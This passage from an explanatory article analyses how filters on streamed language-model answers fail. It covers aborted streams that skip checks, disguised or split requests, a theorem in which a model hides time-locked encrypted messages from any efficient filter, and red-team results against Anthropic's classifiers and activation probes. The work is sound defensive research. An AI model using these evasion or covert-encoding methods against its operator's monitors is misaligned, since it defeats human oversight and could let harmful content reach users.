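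Developer documentation shows that this can happen. AI SDK, the programming toolkit mentioned earlier, lets developers attach code that runs when a stream ends. According to AI SDK's *onEnd not called when stream is aborted*, that code may not run if the user interrupts the stream, because the server closes the response immediately. A filter in that code would then be skipped without any error. One additional setting fixes this by making the server process the interruption and then run the code.

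Netresearch's *ADR-086* (2026), a design record for AI features in the TYPO3 publishing system, specifies that the software screens a streamed answer only "once a stream drains successfully". By that wording, an interrupted answer is not screened. The software keeps at most 50,000 bytes of the answer for the check, and a broken filter doesn't cause an error. Netresearch describes the check as an audit because the user already has the text.

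The developer also has to decide whether the model should keep generating after the user leaves. AI SDK's *Abort and resumable streams* explains that the server can stop generating if the application passes the disconnection on to the model call. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)* describes the opposite design, in which the run continues until it finishes and the output is saved to a log. The complete answer can then be checked, but the operator pays for text that the user may never read.

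An interruption does the most damage when the only check runs after the answer is complete, because the operator loses both the verdict and the record. If the server checks text before releasing it, everything the user has received has already passed. The operator can lose the record of a violation still in the buffer, but the user gains no text by leaving. In either design, the server should run the final check on its own copy of the text, whether the answer finishes, fails or stops because the user left.

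### Testing the whole path

Documentation can't show whether a particular product stops text in time, because the result depends on how the model, filter, gateway and page work together. An operator can test the complete path without producing anything harmful:

1. **Plant a marker.** Configure the filter to treat a meaningless phrase as a violation. Replace the model with a small program that streams a prepared answer at normal speed, with the phrase at a known position and a number on every word after it. The last number that arrives then shows exactly where the stream stopped.
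2. **Record what the client receives.** Save the raw data as it arrives, including error messages and hidden fields. The finished page isn't enough, as Baidu-Chat's hidden answers showed. Run the test through the same route as real users, because the route can determine whether a verdict has any effect. On requests through its REST API, Cloudflare checks a streamed response and logs the result, but sends the client the full stream regardless.
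3. **Make the filter fail.** Let it time out, return an error, and answer so slowly that text piles up. In each case, check whether the marker gets through and whether the operator's monitoring reports the failure.
4. **Disconnect.** Close the connection before the marker, between the marker and the verdict, and just before the end. Then look for a verdict in the server's records.
5. **Count the tokens after the verdict.** Compare the position at which the filter flagged the text with the last numbered word in the recording.

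If the server checks text before releasing it, no part of the marker should reach the client. If the filter runs alongside release, some of the marker will, and the operator can compare the number of tokens that got through with the number the exposure formula predicts. If the formula predicts a stop at token 170 but the recording continues to token 298, text is still reaching the client after the filter's verdict.

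The operator should also test a marker split across two chunks, and repeat all the tests under heavy load, when queues are longest. Rerunning the tests after each update to the gateway or page is worthwhile, because any update can change how a stop takes effect. The marker tests only the delivery path, so the operator still needs realistic examples to measure how well the filter recognises violations.

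### Choosing how much to hold

How much text to hold depends mainly on how much harm a short fragment could do and whether that harm could be undone. Full buffering makes sense when a single sentence could contribute to serious and permanent harm, such as a critical step in making a weapon. A wait of 7.75 seconds is acceptable in such a case, and the filter can check the whole answer at once.

Most users never ask for anything like that, so an operator can reserve full buffering for the riskiest requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes delaying the stream for additional checks as a mild first measure against users who may be violating OpenAI's policies. If the response fails these checks, the user receives no tokens. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, some requests on those two subjects also get an extra check before the response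 appears, which doesn't mean that the user has broken a rule.

A wrongly flagged request then usually delays the answer by a few seconds instead of blocking it, so the operator can flag requests fairly often. If one request in 50 gets full buffering and the rest get sentence-by-sentence release, the average wait for the first word rises by only about 0.14 seconds. However, the system has to flag the request in advance. The pesticide question looks innocent, so its answer might be released sentence by sentence unless the operator buffers every answer about poisons.

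Cisco AI Defense holds the first 1,024 bytes of a streamed answer, then scans for known patterns each time the text grows by at least 500 characters. It runs its full inspection only at the end, because a language-model judge is too slow to use on every chunk. But it holds back any instruction to use a tool until the instruction has passed an inspection. This exception is sensible because a tool might send an email or delete a file, which a later verdict may not be able to reverse.

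An operator could treat other recognisable items in the same way. In *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, marcus_johansson, a developer on the Drupal publishing system, proposes holding back only the text between a start pattern and a stop pattern. If the start pattern is the opening of an image address, the server would hold the address until it is complete and let the rest of the answer stream normally. This would prevent the browser from loading the image before the check. The method wouldn't help with the pesticide instructions, which have no characteristic opening.

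Sentence-by-sentence release is a good default for harms that a few stray words are unlikely to cause, such as a graphic passage that upsets the reader. If the answer may contain personal data, the server should also hold back a margin of text at least as long as the longest item it needs to mask. This margin is much easier to choose than one for harmful instructions, because a phone number or address has a limited length.

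A filter that checks text while it is being released is enough when a violation would only be embarrassing, for example in a brainstorming tool for a company's own staff. Even there, holding back one sentence for checking delays the answer by about half a second, so the operator should have a reason for not doing it. The available filter might, for example, work poorly on fragments and interrupt a large share of harmless answers. In a low-risk tool, it may then be better to check only the finished answer and use the verdicts to find out what goes wrong.

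## What a filter misses even when it checks first

An operator can solve the timing problem by holding back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, but the filter can still pass a violating answer. If it passes the pesticide instructions, the user receives all 481 violating tokens a few seconds later than they would without a filter.

Better training would prevent some of these misses, but several researchers argue that others would remain however good the classifier became. Their arguments are mathematical and rest on assumptions that real products only partly meet.

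### Meaning that survives a disguise

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on a list of slurs, concerns the characters in a text, and a program can check it exactly. A semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for making a poison, concerns what the text means. They argue that no filter that sees only the output can reliably enforce a semantic rule.

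The argument uses reversible transformations, which are ways of rewriting a text so that anyone who knows the method can recover the original. Encryption is one example. There are four steps:

1. If a text is forbidden, a transformed version of it is forbidden too, as long as the recipient can reverse the transformation.
2. The model can apply any transformation that the user describes.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse, and for any permitted text, some transformation would turn a forbidden text into it.
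4. Any permitted text might therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

Step 1 is a reasonable definition, because an encrypted recipe for a poison is as dangerous as a plain one to someone who has the key.

Step 2 is only partly true of real models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each. The model normally got 74.2 percent right, and guessing would get 25 percent. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the output, it got 49 and 32.3 percent. The first attack removed about half of the model's margin over guessing, and the second removed most of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Glukhov and colleagues add that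 a model with a tool for running code could apply a transformation without mistakes.

Step 3 is mathematically correct, but it counts transformations that nobody could use. Some rule turns the pesticide instructions into a particular weather report, but a user would have to already know the instructions to write that rule. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general method that works on an unknown answer. Ordinary encryption is such a method, but its output looks like gibberish, and an operator could block any text the filter can't read. This would cause some false alarms, and it wouldn't stop a disguise that reads like normal prose.

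Step 4 follows only if the filter must never miss anything. A real filter can rely on probability, and nearly every text that looks like a weather report is one. The theorem rules out a guarantee of zero misses, but an operator can still aim for a low miss rate.

The theorem also doesn't cover filters that see the user's request along with the answer, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. If the user explains the transformation in the conversation, such a filter can read the explanation too. But if the request contains a program, the filter may have to work out what the program does, and Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but detecting malicious software is hard on real ones too.

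If the task is narrow enough, a filter doesn't have to judge what a response means. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each response for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The paper gives three reasons: the check doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, it always gives the same result for the same text, and the list of secrets is finite. But a search for an exact string misses disguised versions of it. Disguised output usually got past Xie and colleagues' search for canaries, so a perfect score on one set of attacks may not carry over to another.

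### A forbidden whole from permitted pieces

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* needs no disguise. A user splits a forbidden text into pieces that are harmless on their own, requests each piece in a separate conversation and puts them together afterwards. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. Glukhov and colleagues write this as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

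where w is the forbidden whole, the e's are the pieces and S is the structure that combines them. The filter can check every piece, but it has no access to S or to the other conversations. Holding back one chunk until the next arrives doesn't help here, and neither does a more accurate classifier, because each piece really is harmless.

How serious this is depends on how much the user already has to know. If the pieces are single letters, anyone who can put them in the right order already has the text, but an expert who lacks a single fact can get it by asking one innocent question. A user collecting the pesticide synthesis step by step would need to know what the steps were. A novice would have to ask for the plan first, which the filter could recognise, although Glukhov and colleagues warn that the model may sometimes supply the structure too. They conclude that operators have to assess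 the risk case by case.

They also describe a worst case in which the filter permits only two replies. If the model can follow instructions about which of the two to give, each reply reveals one bit of a forbidden answer, so an output filter can guarantee safety only by permitting a single reply. This attack is far-fetched in practice. The 450-word answer in the running example has about 2,700 characters, or 21,600 bits at eight bits per character, so the user would need 21,600 requests. The model would also have to use the same hidden answer every time, because bits from different answers can't be combined.

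Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier. A system that compares an account's conversations over several weeks may detect that the pieces belong together. However, it has to store those conversations, which creates the leak risks described earlier, and a user can evade it by spreading the requests over several accounts.

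### What Ball and colleagues proved

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a filter that sees both the prompt and the response. They prove that output filtering can be computationally intractable, meaning that a program with unlimited time could do the job, but no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Modern encryption relies on problems that researchers believe to be intractable in this sense.

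The theorem involves a model, a filter that may use more computing power than the model, and a "harmfulness oracle" that assigns each response a harm score. The oracle represents the eventual consequences in the world, so neither the model nor the filter can consult it during use. Put roughly, the theorem is:

for every model M, there are a model M′ and an oracle H′ such that H′ scores the outputs of M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M

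The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard one asks for the remainder when a huge power of r is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

The primes p and q are secret. Without them, the only known way to find the answer is to start with r and square t times in a row. Extra computers hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows p and q can shrink the exponent first. With p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The puzzle's maker divides the exponent, 1,024, by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, keeps the remainder, 16, and needs only four squarings for the same answer. In a realistic puzzle, t could be a trillion and the maker would still need only a few thousand squarings.

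A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens. The altered model, M′, replaces these numbers with an encrypted message locked by such a puzzle. Well-encrypted messages look like random numbers, so the text has practically the same statistics as ordinary text from M. The oracle recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle and scores the response by the hidden message.

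The theorem establishes that any model has some altered version that defeats every efficient filter. This doesn't mean that every practical filter fails, because Ball and colleagues had to design that version for the purpose. The theorem also requires responses with enough randomness to hide a message in, which a short factual answer doesn't have.

The harm in the theorem is also unusual. In the main version, solving the puzzle takes exponentially long, so a human reader couldn't extract the message either. The oracle can extract it only because the theorem doesn't require the oracle to be a practical program. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out in restating the result that an oracle that could be computed would itself be a filter. An easier puzzle would also work, but only against faster, weaker filters.

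The pesticide instructions are different because they are useful only if the reader can understand them, and the filter can judge the same words. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

The theorem is therefore most relevant when an operator doesn't trust the model itself, and less relevant when a user tricks an ordinary model. Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that their attack is artificial by pointing out that contrived attacks have become real before. In 2016, someone stole over $60 million by exploiting a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had until then been a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee against a model that may be working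 against its operator. But their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than the theorem if "safety" means an acceptably low rate of harm.

### Filters with a limited number of queries

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) ask whether safety training and a filter can together eliminate harmful outputs. They assume that training makes harmful outputs rarer but never impossible. The filter may query the model at most q times per prompt, for instance by drawing q candidate answers, before it selects what the user receives. Their main proposition is that for each q, there is a rate of harmful outputs above zero that no such filter can get below.

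The result they prove most fully is that if training leaves harmful outputs possible, the total probability of those outputs stays above zero, which nearly restates the assumption. They only sketch proofs for the two results about filters, and both concern specially constructed cases. One relies on cryptographic assumptions, as Ball and colleagues do. The other gives a minimum harmful rate proportional to d ÷ m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful category and m is the number of queries the filter gets, so the minimum falls towards zero as m grows.

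The main proposition also needs a further condition, because a filter that refuses every request never releases anything harmful. The condition could be that the filter must return one of the answers it drew. The chance of releasing a harmful answer then has a minimum, but it can be tiny. If 30 percent of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and the answers are independent, a filter that draws 16 of them will get only harmful ones about four times in a billion.

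In their experiments, Dutt and colleagues found much higher rates. The table shows the share of outputs that counted as harmful when a filter drew several candidates and chose the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

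Dutt and colleagues describe the rates as levelling off above zero, but the largest model's rate fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so it may still be falling. The rates probably stay high because a model gives a harmful answer to some prompts nearly every time, so choosing among candidates can't help with those prompts.

The way Dutt and colleagues labelled the outputs is a bigger problem. They used a fixed rule based on keywords and refusal phrases to decide which outputs counted as harmful. A filter that applied the same rule and refused whenever it matched would have reduced the measured rate of harmful outputs to zero. The experiments therefore show the limits of picking the least risky answer, which is a weaker defence than blocking. The researchers acknowledge that no human checked the labels and that the measured rates aren't definitive lower bounds.

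### Judging the whole exchange

The main response to disguised output has been to give the filter more context. Anthropic's 2025 system, which Sharma and colleagues describe, used separate classifiers for the input and the output. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past it. In one, the user scattered a harmful request through harmless material, so the input classifier didn't recognise it. In the other, the model's answer used innocent words or metaphors for dangerous things, so it looked harmless unless it was read alongside the request.

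An exchange classifier replaced the input classifier and was tested without a separate output classifier. It judges the prompt first, then the response in batches as the model writes it, each time with the conversation so far as input. That input therefore includes the explanation of the disguise as well as the disguised text. Access to the prompt also makes the prompt shortcut possible.

The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the final version, a detector called a probe, which needs very little compute, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Because a flag only triggers a second check, the probe's threshold can be low, like that of Cao and colleagues'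 video guard.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
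|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1 percent to the computing for Claude Opus 4.

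The refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 2025 and January 2026. Some of the refused requests may have deserved refusal, so the false alarm rate could be lower. Anthropic calls the 0.05 percent rate an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of requests, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused slightly fewer requests than the final one.

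### What 1,700 hours of attacks established

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

This is good evidence that the system is hard for skilled people to break in limited time, but not that it is unbreakable. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A similar effort might succeed against the final system.

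The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it appears in the table. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have yielded between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the testers who attacked the last two had four new questions and a different reward scheme.

The tests covered only weapons questions, a subject on which Anthropic can spell out in some detail what it allows and forbids. Judging whether a passage about self-harm will distress a reader, or whether a phone number is private, is different, and a filter that does well on weapons questions won't necessarily do well on these.

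### Reading the model's activations

The probe in the final system doesn't read the text at all. It uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm at token t = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Like ToRA and SingProbe, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

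Probes might also help with disguised text. To write a disguised answer, the model generally has to work out what it is disguising, so its activations may reveal the real subject when the words don't. Anthropic claims that activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the output.

The evidence for the probe is promising but indirect. Roughly 1.4 percent of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts got past the best probe, which was nearly as good as the larger classifier's result. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. But because the attempts were already recorded, nobody was adapting them to the probe. The testers who attacked the final system could adapt, but they faced the probe and the classifier together, so their results don't show how well the probe would resist adaptive attacks alone. The probe also flagged harmless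 scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

The 1.4 percent figure also doesn't account for when the classifier flagged an attack. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small neural network on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and report F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 percent on three safety datasets. It was competitive on two of them with separate safety models hundreds of times its size. They argue that an attacker who can't see the activations can't easily counter a detector that uses them.

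Khatri and colleagues did not test robustness to attack, which they list as future work. Their 99 percent figure comes from the plain requests in a dataset called WildJailbreak, without its jailbreaks. Every change to a prompt changes the activations, so an attacker who can't see them can still search for a wording that passes by trying many prompts and observing which ones get blocked. Most of the work also concerns harmful prompts, so it offers little evidence about catching an answer that turns harmful partway through.

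The theory also doesn't settle whether a filter with access to the model's internals would be enough. Glukhov and colleagues left activations out of their analysis and doubted that anyone could guarantee reliable detection from them. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter without access to the internals isn't enough, but they don't prove that access would make it so.

A filter that reads the model's activations can't identify who is collecting permitted pieces, either. If a chemistry student and someone assembling a synthesis ask the same question in a new conversation, the model processes identical text, so its activations contain nothing that distinguishes the two users.
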